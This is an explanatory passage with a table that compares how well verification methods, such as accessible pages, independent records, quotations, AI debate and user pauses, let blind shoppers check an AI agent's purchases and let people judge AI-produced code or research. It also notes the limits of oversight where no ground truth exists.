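| Method | For a blind buyer | For someone judging an AI's code or research |
|---|---|---|
| A page that works with a screen reader | Gives access to the evidence | Changes nothing if the person can already read it |
| A helper without special training | Often enough | Seldom enough |
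| An independent record | Confirms the order and the price | Available for some results, not for a whole line of reasoning |
| Verified quotations | Confirm what the page says | Confirm that a source says something, not that the conclusion follows |
| Debate between two AIs | Usually slower than reading the order | May help, especially if the judge lacks information |
| Training on actual results | Works where a program can inspect the cart or order | Works only where someone can establish the right answer |
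| Pauses for the user's choice | Let the user decide matters of taste | Help with goals, but not with judging whether the work is correct |

Methods that bring people closer to the original evidence carry over best to blind and low-vision users. They can also help automatic judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving an AI judge the source article cut its false alarm rate from 80% to 31%. Sighted users overlook much of what is in front of them, so they would also benefit from complete fields copied from the page and from questions about their preferences.

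A method's success in checking purchases is weak evidence that it will work on code or research that nobody can judge. A shop's receipt settles whether an order exists because the shop decides what counts as an order, but there is no comparable record to show whether an AI's new theory is right.

Some everyday tasks combine both problems. If an agent chooses health insurance for a blind user, an accessible copy of the policy lets the user check the premium and the deductible. But it is hard for anyone, including a sighted relative who reads the same pages, to judge whether the policy suits the user's medical needs. The user then needs both a document they can read and someone who understands insurance.
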